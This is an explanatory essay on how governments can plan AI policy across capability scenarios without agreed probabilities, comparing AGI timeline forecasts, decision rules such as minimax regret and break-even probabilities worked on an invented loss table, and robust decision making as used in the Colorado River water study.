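# Planning AI policy across a range of capability scenarios

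## Why official bodies give a range of AI futures instead of one forecast

Planning artificial intelligence (AI) policy across capability scenarios means choosing laws, budgets and institutions that have to work in several possible futures, because nobody can yet show which one will happen. A capability scenario describes what AI systems could do by a given date. In one scenario for 2030, AI does little more than it does now, while in another it outperforms every human expert. A labour ministry or a cybersecurity agency would prepare very differently for these two scenarios, and many of the preparations take years.

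The best-known official set of scenarios is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments and several international organisations. According to the report, AI progress between now and 2030 could slow or level off, continue at about its recent pace, or speed up dramatically, for instance if AI systems start to do AI research themselves. The report gives no probabilities for these three scenarios, which makes them an unweighted range. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, and the UK government have also published sets of scenarios.

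Official bodies leave out the odds because the future of AI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. A fire insurer, by contrast, faces risk with known odds, because it can use decades of claims to work out how many houses will burn, though not which ones. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, have no such record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its methods, and that nobody independent has validated its most influential models.

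The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes some probabilities on the question that separates its fastest scenario from the others, which is whether AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong prediction records, gave it 8%, or 18% assuming AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects. The report adopts none of these figures. It concludes that the uncertainty creates "extreme planning challenges", because decades of progress could happen in years if each advance speeds up the next.

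### How far forecasts differed at the end of 2026

Since that report came out in February, some forecasters have come to expect the fast scenario much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

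Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then tried several extrapolations. The central dates for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 (their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure) to mid-2028 (a projection of the productivity gains that AI company staff report). The revision depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure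 near the low end would remove much of the surprise that drove the revision.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. On November 27, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published a discussion between them, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel summarised their main disagreement as the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil puts it at around 20% in Patel's summary, and at 10–20% over three years in the conversation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

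Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether a software-only singularity is likely. In this scenario, AI systems find ways to make more progress with a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data. This produces better AI systems, which find more ways to do the same. If the loop runs for long enough, something like ten years of progress could arrive in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to have much confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) presents a third view. Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

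Surveys of larger groups produce much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers conducted in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, those medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, because the 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees this century.

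*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A journal published the study in October 2025, but the researchers answered in October 2023, before the progress of the past three years.

Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading companies.

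Recent forecasting records are some evidence against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. In one example of underestimation, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

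That record is an imperfect guide to when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagree about what follows from a high score, and Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as an example.

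### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Much of the gap between a forecast of 2027 and a forecast of 2050 comes from predicting different things. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman researcher, which has to master one line of work inside one company. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. It also has to be on sale for no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour, and a majority of the panel has to agree that all this has happened. Each added condition can only make the date later. If a company built a system in 2028 that surpassed every human expert and kept it for internal use, Lifland and colleagues would have been roughly right, but the panel's conditions would not have been met.

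The wording of a question alone can shift forecasts by decades. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the time businesses need to deploy a technology, but the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably fill every occupation. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to justify, and seems to show that people aren't firmly committed to such dates. Sarma and colleagues also note that framing the question differently can move the answers by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

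Definitions explain much less of the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Both estimated the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and one estimate was at least two and a half times the other. More generally, Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would shrink the published range from most of a century to perhaps a couple of decades, but it would not settle whether the dramatic changes come in this government's term or a later one.

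Forecasts like these are also awkward for an official body to adopt because they change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" (the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. A big revision followed in November. An official report that used this group's probabilities would have needed correcting twice in a year.

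The fastest forecasts also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, and that is partly up to governments. A government that announced a probability of superhuman AI by 2028 would be partly predicting its own actions.

### Two ways to plan

Governments cannot simply wait for experts to agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, risk committing to measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those who wait for firm evidence may get it only after the damage is done. Faster AI progress makes the dilemma worse, because every measure takes time to start working after governments decide on it. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues warn that, if these forecasters are right, governments would have to do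 much of their preparation in far less time, and events might overtake it altogether.

One way to plan is to estimate how likely each danger is, rank the dangers, and prepare for those at the top of the list. This predict-then-act approach works well for house fires, and it helps a treasury decide where to stop spending. With AI, the ranking depends on which experts the planners ask. Kokotajlo thinks AI beyond any human expert is more likely than not before 2029, which would put it at the top of the list. By Erdil's estimate it is an outlier, so a ministry that prepares only for the most likely futures would drop it. A careful planner would multiply likelihood by harm, which puts the improbable disaster back on the list, but that calculation still needs a probability, and the experts have not agreed on one.

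Patel reports that the two forecasters agreed that the situation is extreme enough to need a sensible plan whether the probability is 20% or 50%. Sarma and colleagues observe that military planners debate the odds of a war over Taiwan but prepare for one without waiting for consensus. They want governments to treat AGI forecasts the same way, using them to build scenarios and choosing those that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with.

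That is close to the other way of planning, monitor and adapt, in which planners prepare for many futures at once, watch which one is unfolding, and adjust. A signpost is an observable sign of which scenario is unfolding, such as the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. A trigger is the level of a signpost at which an action agreed beforehand begins. Sarma and colleagues suggest a trigger of 50% for that share, at which planners would take the modest step of revising any assumptions that depend on AGI arriving late. A no-regret measure is one said to be worth its cost in every scenario considered, so planners can start on it without waiting for a signpost. Sarma and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of measure when they say that investment in innovation should continue whatever one believes about timelines.

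Monitoring helps only if the warning signal comes early enough for public bodies to respond before the event. Lifland and colleagues went from "haven't changed much" to "incredibly urgent" in twelve weeks, and few public bodies can pass a regulation or staff an agency that fast. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. AI companies are also best placed to measure how far AI has automated their research, but they have competitive reasons to keep the answer private.

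There are two main worries about how an official will respond to a report that gives three futures without probabilities. The first is paralysis. If anything from a plateau to superintelligence is possible by 2030, almost no measure looks clearly justified, and waiting for the next report feels responsible. The second is middle-case planning, in which the official treats the central scenario as the forecast and prepares only for it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the central scenario is that progress continues at about its recent pace, which can look like the most likely outcome even if nobody calls it that. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". Climate scientists have argued for decades over whether to attach probabilities to their scenarios.

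Publishing odds might help with one of these failures but do little for the other. If the extremes turned out to be likely, published odds could move readers away from the middle of the range. But an official who does not know what to do about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion may be just as stuck as one who has no number.

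## Decision theory: choosing a policy when scenarios have no probabilities

An official who has three scenarios and no probabilities for them still has to choose a policy, even if that policy is to wait. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules that work without probabilities. These rules often lead to different policies from the same facts, so choosing a rule largely determines the policy.

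Luce and Raiffa's standard text *Games and Decisions* (1957) distinguishes choices under certainty, risk and uncertainty. A fire insurer chooses under risk because it knows the odds, while a ministry given a range of AI scenarios without probabilities chooses under uncertainty.

Planners usually start with a table that has policies as rows, scenarios as columns, and the loss from each policy in each scenario as the cells. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that building this table already involves many decisions, including which policies to consider and how to divide the scenarios. The table also assumes that the policy doesn't affect which scenario occurs. That is doubtful for AI, since governments can slow development. It is also doubtful for power grids. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*,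 note that an investment can help bring about the future that suits it.

Suppose a government has to decide how much capacity to build for overseeing AI and responding to AI emergencies. It has four options. If it waits, it does nothing until it knows more. If it plans for continuation, it staffs its agencies for AI that keeps improving at its recent pace. If it chooses the full build-up, it prepares for take-off at once, which wastes a lot if progress slows. If it chooses expandable capacity, it sets up a small agency now, with legal powers and standing contracts that let it grow quickly. The invented losses below combine what each policy costs with the harm it fails to prevent, on a scale from 0 (best) to 100 (worst).

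| Policy | Slow progress | Continuing progress | Take-off | Worst loss | Largest regret | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 46.7 |
| Plan for continuation | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Full build-up now | 45 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 35.0 |
| Expandable capacity | 15 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 28.3 |

### What each rule recommends

Planners can easily adopt middle-case planning without meaning to, though it is hardly a rule. They look only at the continuing column and choose to plan for continuation because it has the lowest loss there. If take-off comes, that choice has a loss of 80.

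Under the worst-case rule, a planner chooses the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. Here the planner would choose the full build-up, which never loses more than 45. Economists call the rule minimax when they count losses and maximin when they count benefits. *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2024) quotes the statistician Abraham Wald, who defended the rule in 1950 as generally reasonable for someone who has no prior probabilities.

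A scenario in which the choice of policy barely matters can strongly influence what the worst-case rule recommends. Suppose the planner adds a fourth scenario, a catastrophe that costs 200 under every policy except waiting, which saves a little money and costs 199. The rule now recommends waiting because its worst case is one point better. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, in a passage reproduced on cemmap lecture slides. He complained that, in some cases, a planner who follows it would act as if in complete ignorance no matter how much relevant evidence there was.

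Savage's alternative was minimax regret. The regret of a policy in a scenario is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available policy achieves there. In take-off the lowest loss is 30, so expandable capacity, with a loss of 50, has a regret of 20. Its regret is 15 in slow progress and 10 in continuing progress. The planner chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is expandable capacity, with a largest regret of 20. The catastrophe scenario would not change this choice, because no policy has a regret above 1 there.

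Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, favours minimax regret because a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every scenario. Anderson and Zachary offer modest numerical support. With two scenarios, three options and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, they found that minimax regret had an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

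A planner can also satisfice, by setting a limit and accepting any policy that stays within it in every scenario. This comes closest to what people usually mean by a robust policy. With a limit of 50, both expandable capacity and the full build-up pass. With a limit of 45, only the full build-up passes, and with a limit of 40, no policy does. Because the result depends on the limit, the planner needs a good reason for choosing it. In an example Helgeson describes, based on the reservoirs that supply the Boston area, the limit is a service standard of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability. The analysts worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing system would fall short. They then had to judge only whether the future would be too dry, which takes much less climate forecasting than a full set of probabilities. A ministry could similarly ask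 what AI would have to be able to do before its cybersecurity agency could no longer cope. Robust decision making applies the same idea to thousands of modelled futures.

The remaining two rules use averages. With equal weights, the planner averages the three losses in each row, and expandable capacity has the lowest result, 28.3. With expected value, the planner weights each loss by the probability of its scenario, so somebody has to supply the probabilities.

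In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper on how much governments should spend on infrastructure, Manski applied several decision rules, including the worst-case rule, minimax regret and expected welfare, to the same partial knowledge. Depending on the rule, a planner could reasonably choose from a wide range of spending levels, and so favor a small government or a large one.

### How weights return unnoticed

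Equal weights depend on how a report happens to divide up the future, so they are not neutral. Suppose the next edition splits slow progress in two, one version caused by a shortage of electricity and the other by a shortage of data. It also splits continuing progress according to whether open or closed models lead, and leaves take-off as it was. If the losses in each pair are the same, the average loss over the five scenarios is 24 for both expandable capacity and planning for continuation. Although nobody has learned anything about AI, the former clear winner now ties for first place because the weight on take-off has fallen from a third to a fifth.

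Minimax regret and the worst-case rule do not have this problem, because duplicating a scenario leaves the maximum unchanged. But they are sensitive to which extreme scenarios are on the list. If take-off had been left out as too speculative, the largest regret would be 10 for planning for continuation and 15 for expandable capacity, and the planner would choose to plan for continuation. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

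Zachary (2016) proved a general version of this in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*. When the decision is a single quantity, such as how much to build, and the cost curves are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), two extreme scenarios determine the answer. The other scenarios don't affect it unless they become more extreme than those two.

Zachary's example was the electricity capacity that Great Britain needed to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The system operator, then National Grid, had 19 scenarios and used minimax regret, which British planners call least worst regret. Two fairly minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. A planner who assigned a probability of 0.68 to the low-demand variant, 0.32 to the cold winter and zero to the other 17 scenarios would have reached the same figure. National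 Grid had avoided stating any probabilities, and probably nobody there believed these particular ones.

The choice of scenarios hardly mattered in this case. Equal weights on the five main scenarios gave 47.7 gigawatts, and equal weights on all 19 gave 48.0. Zachary attributes the agreement partly to the scenarios being spaced fairly evenly between the extremes. Results may not agree as closely for AI scenarios that run from a plateau to superintelligence, because the distance between the last two can be larger than all the rest.

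Britain's planners have had to correct for the problem more than once. Minimax regret helped to decide which lines to reinforce in network planning, and the operator added a check called "implied scenario weights" to catch spurious recommendations, according to a review on the website of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which has since taken over the job. NESO still uses minimax regret for electricity capacity, but since 2025 it has used its judgement to add a risk premium to the result. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which advises the UK government, explains that the premium became necessary because NESO now includes fewer scenarios in the regret analysis. The premium keeps the recommended reliability in line with earlier years.

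Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP: Economic Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a note written for NESO, call the method's objectivity "illusory". That seems right, and it applies to AI as well. The writers of an unweighted range have declined to give probabilities, but a planner who applies any of these rules to their scenarios still relies on their choice of scenarios in much the same way.

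### Break-even probabilities

A planner can avoid inventing a probability by working out how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. Let *t* be the probability of take-off, with the remainder split equally between slow and continuing progress. Planning for continuation then has an expected loss of 10(1 − *t*) + 80*t*, or 10 + 70*t*. Expandable capacity loses 15 in one of the calmer scenarios and 20 in the other, an average of 17.5, so its expected loss is 17.5(1 − *t*) + 50*t*, or 17.5 + 32.5*t*. The two are equal when *t* is 0.2. Expandable capacity is therefore better than planning for continuation if take-off is more than 20% likely, and the official only has to judge whether it is.

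The same arithmetic gives the full build-up an expected loss of 37.5 − 7.5*t*, which is lower than that of expandable capacity when take-off is more than 50% likely. Splitting the remaining probability equally is another hidden weight, and changing the split changes the results. If *s* is the probability of slow progress and *c* is the probability of continuing progress, expandable capacity has a lower expected loss than planning for continuation whenever 30*t* is greater than 5*s* + 10*c*. The break-even probability of take-off is 14% if all of the remainder goes to slow progress and 25% if it all goes to continuing progress. Waiting has the lowest expected loss of the four policies only if slow progress is at least 71% likely.

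This makes disagreements between forecasters easier to handle. Suppose take-off in the table means AI beyond any human expert before 2029, the event that Kokotajlo and Erdil argued about. Erdil's figure of around 20% is at the lower break-even point, and Kokotajlo's, above 50%, is past the upper one. Expandable capacity has the lowest expected loss at every probability between 20% and 50%, so with these invented losses a minister could act without resolving much of the argument. With other losses, a break-even point might fall in the middle of that range, and the minister would then know which disagreement was worth paying someone to investigate.

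Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in the main report that the note by Dent and colleagues accompanies, recommended that NESO use a systematic version of this, which they call robust Bayesian analysis. Network planners had been comparing investments across four scenarios without probabilities. Palmer and colleagues used an example based on past data, with five possible grid reinforcements and so 32 combinations to choose from. They tried probabilities from 0 to 1 for every scenario, and building all five reinforcements was cheapest in 99.4% of cases. In the remaining cases, one particular scenario always had a probability of 10% or less, so a planner who thought that scenario was more likely than that could conclude that building all five was cheapest.

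They then raised the cost of building all five in a single scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%. Minimax regret now favoured leaving one reinforcement out. The sweep of probabilities did too, but in only 57% of cases. That percentage showed that the decision was close, which minimax regret alone does not show.

Palmer and colleagues label these percentages "confidence" and suggest telling ministers and the public things like "90% confidence in this being the best option". But the sweep treats every combination of probabilities as equally believable, which is another set of weights. The same sweep over the invented AI table puts expandable capacity first in about 36% of combinations, planning for continuation in 30%, the full build-up in 27% and waiting in 7%. This doesn't mean that expandable capacity has a 36% chance of being right. The break-even points are the useful output, because an official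 can compare them with actual beliefs about AI.

### Options that nobody chooses

A well-known defect of minimax regret is that adding a policy that is not chosen can change which of the others is. Suppose someone proposes a fifth policy, an emergency mobilisation that puts much of the economy to work on AI defence. It loses 90 in slow progress, 70 in continuing progress and 0 in take-off. The best available result in take-off is now 0, down from 30, so every other policy's regret in take-off rises by 30. The largest regret for expandable capacity becomes 50, while the full build-up, with regrets of 45, 20 and 30, still has a largest regret of 45. Minimax regret therefore switches from expandable capacity to the full build-up, although the losses of both are unchanged and the mobilisation, with a largest regret of 90, is not chosen.

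The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954. The rule violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which an option that nobody chooses should not affect the choice among the others. Anderson and Zachary show that if a policy is the single best one in even one scenario, somebody can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a decoy option with suitable costs. They worry that firms competing for public contracts could do this, but a lobbyist or a rival department could too.

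Splitting a decision between departments can also change the result, and the worst-case rule shares this weakness. Anderson and Zachary consider two identical projects and two scenarios. Carrying out a project costs 3 in scenario A and nothing in scenario B, while skipping it costs nothing in A and 4 in B. A department that considers one project alone will approve it, because its worst-case cost is 3 if it goes ahead and 4 if it doesn't. Two departments deciding separately will therefore approve both projects, for a worst-case cost of 6. A treasury that considers the projects together will approve only one, which lowers the worst-case cost to 4. Expected value avoids this conflict if costs add up across projects and everyone uses the same probabilities.

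*Credible Planning under Uncertainty* replies that Chernoff found the result unreasonable without showing that it does harm. Manski argues there that planners should care about how well people fare under the chosen policy, and that minimax regret does not force them to accept a policy that another beats in every scenario. The economist Klaus Nehring went further in 2009, arguing that a robust choice naturally depends on its context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

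This has some merit. If a mobilisation could reduce the losses from take-off to nothing, then those losses are more avoidable than the planner had thought, and it is natural to regret them more. But writing another proposal does not make expandable capacity any worse for the people who would live with it. A government that uses minimax regret should at least check whether its answer stays the same when it removes the options it would never adopt. Switching to another rule will not remove every problem. According to a University of Milan (2024) course on decision-making, no rule for choosing in complete ignorance can have all the properties one would want.

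### Should planners state probabilities anyway?

Bayesians, who think that people should express their uncertainty as probabilities, take these problems as evidence that planners should assign probabilities to scenarios. Their main theorem, which Savage published in 1954, proves that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove a related result for regret. If there are at least three options, any rule that combines regrets smoothly and ignores irrelevant alternatives amounts to minimising expected loss under some probabilities. A planner who uses regret therefore has to either accept probabilities or let irrelevant alternatives affect the choice.

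Some Bayesians claim that every sensible choice implies probabilities, so planners might as well state them. They rely on complete class theorems, which go back to Wald. These show that, under suitable conditions, if no other option beats a given option in every scenario, then that option is a best choice under some assignment of probabilities to the scenarios.

The Bayesian claim holds when planners can mix policies freely, but it can fail when they have to take all of one or all of another. In an example by Anderson and Zachary, option *x* loses 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios, option *y* loses 0, 5 and 2, and option *z* loses 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret and the worst-case rule both select *x*, but no set of probabilities gives *x* the lowest expected loss. If the planner can put half the money into *y* and half into *z*, and the losses average out, the mixture loses 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which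 is less than *x* loses in every scenario. Many AI measures, such as banning something or founding a regulator, are all-or-nothing and can't be mixed this way.

Manski argues that planners should mix policies where they can. A planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better, and who wants to minimise the largest regret, will give each treatment to part of the population to avoid giving everyone the worse one. In the AI table, a budget split equally between planning for continuation and the full build-up would have a largest regret of 27.5, assuming its losses were the average of the two policies' losses. The largest regret is 50 for planning for continuation alone and 45 for the full build-up alone. Expandable capacity still does better than the split, with a largest regret of 20.

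Manski's main objection to the Bayesian argument, in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, is that the theorems show only that some probabilities would fit a choice, not how to find credible ones. He also quotes the statistician James Berger, who warned that a Bayesian analysis can satisfy all the axioms and still be terrible in practice if its starting probabilities are inappropriate. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that many reasonable people deliberately make choices that fit no set of probabilities, and stand by those choices after reflection.

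According to Manski, invented numbers also do harm, because policymakers who believe a precise forecast see no reason to fund research that would improve it or measures that would protect them if it turned out wrong. This could happen with AI. A treasury could easily treat an official 20% chance of take-off like an inflation forecast, even though forecasters might revise it within months.

A planner who can't give a scenario a single probability can use imprecise probabilities, which require only a lower and an upper bound. The planner works out the worst expected loss for each policy within those bounds and chooses the policy with the smallest. Suppose the planner puts the probability of take-off between 10% and 40% and splits the remaining probability equally among the other scenarios. The worst expected loss is 30.5 for expandable capacity, 36.75 for the full build-up, 38 for planning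 for continuation and 52 for waiting. Setting the bounds still requires judgement, but forecasters who would never agree on a single probability might agree on a range.

The two camps are closer in practice than in theory. Dent and colleagues maintain that Bayesian analysis is in principle the only scientifically rational approach, but they want planners to vary the probabilities and look for a policy that stays close to the best. They also accept that under deep uncertainty it may be enough to set bounds on many of the probabilities, and that some methods do without formal probabilities, though relative likelihoods still matter. They thought Britain's electricity network was too well understood to need such methods. AI looks much more like a case of deep uncertainty, because it has many branching points and the odds are disputed.

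A 2020 study of network planning by Mancarella and colleagues, on NESO's website, judged the operator's version of minimax regret to be at the forefront of practice. None of the system operators it surveyed seemed to put probabilities on their scenarios. In 2025, Palmer and colleagues recommended replacing the operator's minimax regret method. One reason for the change, according to the project's NESO page, was that the operator is moving to a single planned pathway for the nearer term and so will no longer have several near-term scenarios to compare.

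The Bayesians are right that a decision made without stating probabilities still depends on them. That doesn't mean a body like the one behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* should publish odds. A ministry can take an unweighted range of scenarios, publish the losses it assumes, and state the probability above which it would change course and whether it thinks the true probability is above or below that threshold. Critics can then challenge that judgement, and nobody has to pretend to know whether the chance of take-off is 23% or 31%. The losses remain a weak point because they are hardly easier to estimate than the probabilities, and a ministry that wants a particular answer can adjust them to get it.

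### When waiting for information pays

The analysis so far assumes that the planner decides once, today. In practice a government can often wait and learn, and the table gives a rough estimate of the value of doing so. With equal weights, the best policy available today has an expected loss of 28.3. If the planner could find out which scenario was coming before choosing, the losses would be 0, 10 or 30, an average of 13.3. Perfect information is therefore worth 15 points, which is the most that any real forecast or monitoring programme could be worth.

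Information also takes time to arrive. Suppose the government waits a year and then learns which scenario it is in. If progress is slow, it has lost nothing. If progress continues, it starts planning for continuation a year late and loses 25 instead of 10. If take-off has begun, it rushes into a late build-up. Waiting then beats building expandable capacity today only if the late build-up keeps the loss in take-off below 60, because at 60 the average loss from waiting is (0 + 25 + 60)/3, or 28.3, the same as from building today. If the build-up has a lead time of two years and take-off lasts six months, the loss in take-off will be close to 100, which raises the average loss from waiting to about 42 and makes it worse than building today.

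Waiting for a better estimate is also pointless when it would not change the decision. If a ministry would choose expandable capacity whether next year's forecast put the probability of take-off at 25% or 45%, it gains nothing by waiting for that forecast. The break-even points show which estimates would change the decision.

When electricity demand approaches the limit of a local network, the company that runs it can reinforce the network now, or it can pay customers to be flexible about when they use power and build later. National Grid DSO's *Distribution Network Options Assessment Roadmap* (2025) describes how the company sets a ceiling price for this flexibility, equal to what it gains by putting off construction. The calculation uses a single "Best View" scenario, so there is nothing to learn by waiting, and the price can reflect only the benefit of building later. De Corato and Kaloudas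 (2025), in *Enhancing the Real Options CBA tool*, note that the industry's shared tool can also handle several scenarios, either by weighting them or by using minimax regret. It then includes the option value of flexibility, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A ministry that planned AI policy around only a middle scenario would miss that value too.

Building expandable capacity also means accepting some extra loss to keep a choice open. Compared with waiting, it loses 15 points more if progress is slow, but 20 fewer if progress continues and 50 fewer if take-off comes. The advantage in take-off depends on the agency being able to expand in time. If slow hiring and procurement raised the take-off loss from 50 to 65, expandable capacity would have the same average loss as planning for continuation, 33.3, and above 65 it would be the worse choice.

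## Modelling: testing policies against many futures

Plans depend on dozens of uncertain quantities, which combine into thousands of possible futures. People writing scenarios by hand would think of only a few of them. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, uses a computer to test a plan in thousands of futures and find what the failures have in common. Planners don't have to agree beforehand on how likely each future is.

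Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of war. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, everyone knew which forces each side had, and the British fleet faced a long voyage south. Sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict how the war would go before the fleet arrived. The modellers refused, saying their simulations were for insight. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. Robust decision making is one answer to them, because a model that can't predict a war may still help analysts find which assumptions a war plan relies on.

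### How robust decision making works

Analysts begin by working with decision-makers to list the available policies, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success, and the relationships that determine how well each policy does in each future. These relationships usually take the form of a computer model. The group also sets a threshold for each measure, beyond which a policy counts as having failed.

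The analysts then test every policy against a large set of futures. Each future is one combination of the uncertainties, such as a certain sequence of wet and dry years and a certain rate of population growth. The analysts choose varied futures to make the test demanding, and they don't try to match how often each one would occur.

The runs produce a large database of successes and failures. In the next step, called scenario discovery, an algorithm searches the database for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a slice that contains few failures, until failures make up most of what remains.

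Analysts judge such a description by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description. Density is the share of futures that are failures among those that fit the description. A description that fits every future has 100% coverage but usually low density, while one that fits a single disastrous future has 100% density but almost no coverage. Analysts look for a description that scores high on both and mentions only two or three uncertainties, so that decision makers can remember it and watch for the conditions it describes.

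Next, the analysts compare policies, for instance by plotting how often each one fails against its cost. They can also calculate break-even probabilities, since the search has identified the event whose probability matters.

Finally, the group revises the policy to cope with the conditions in which it failed, often by adding a signpost and a further measure to take if the signpost appears. The analysts test the revised policy in the same way, and the cycle repeats until the group is satisfied or runs out of ideas.

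Planners still need a rule for choosing among the policies that remain. Many analysts favour the policy that performs acceptably in the most futures, while some use minimax regret. Counting futures reintroduces hidden weights if analysts have generated far more futures of one kind than another.

### The Colorado River study

One of the most extensive applications of the method is to the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states. A 1922 agreement promises 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to the four upper states and the same to the three lower ones (an acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep). Mexico gets another 1.5 million under a 1944 treaty. In 2010, the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, began to examine whether the river could keep meeting these demands until 2060. They published the results in the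 *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012). RAND supplied the methods for finding vulnerabilities and comparing remedies, as Groves, Fischbach and colleagues describe in a 2013 report.

To represent the river's future flow, the analysts drew 1,959 sequences of wet and dry years from the records of the past century, a reconstruction of nearly 1,250 years of flow, a blend of the two, and climate models. They combined each sequence with six scenarios for water demand and two sets of rules for running the main reservoirs after 2026, which made 23,508 futures. They ran every future through the bureau's long-term planning model, which simulates 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users month by month.

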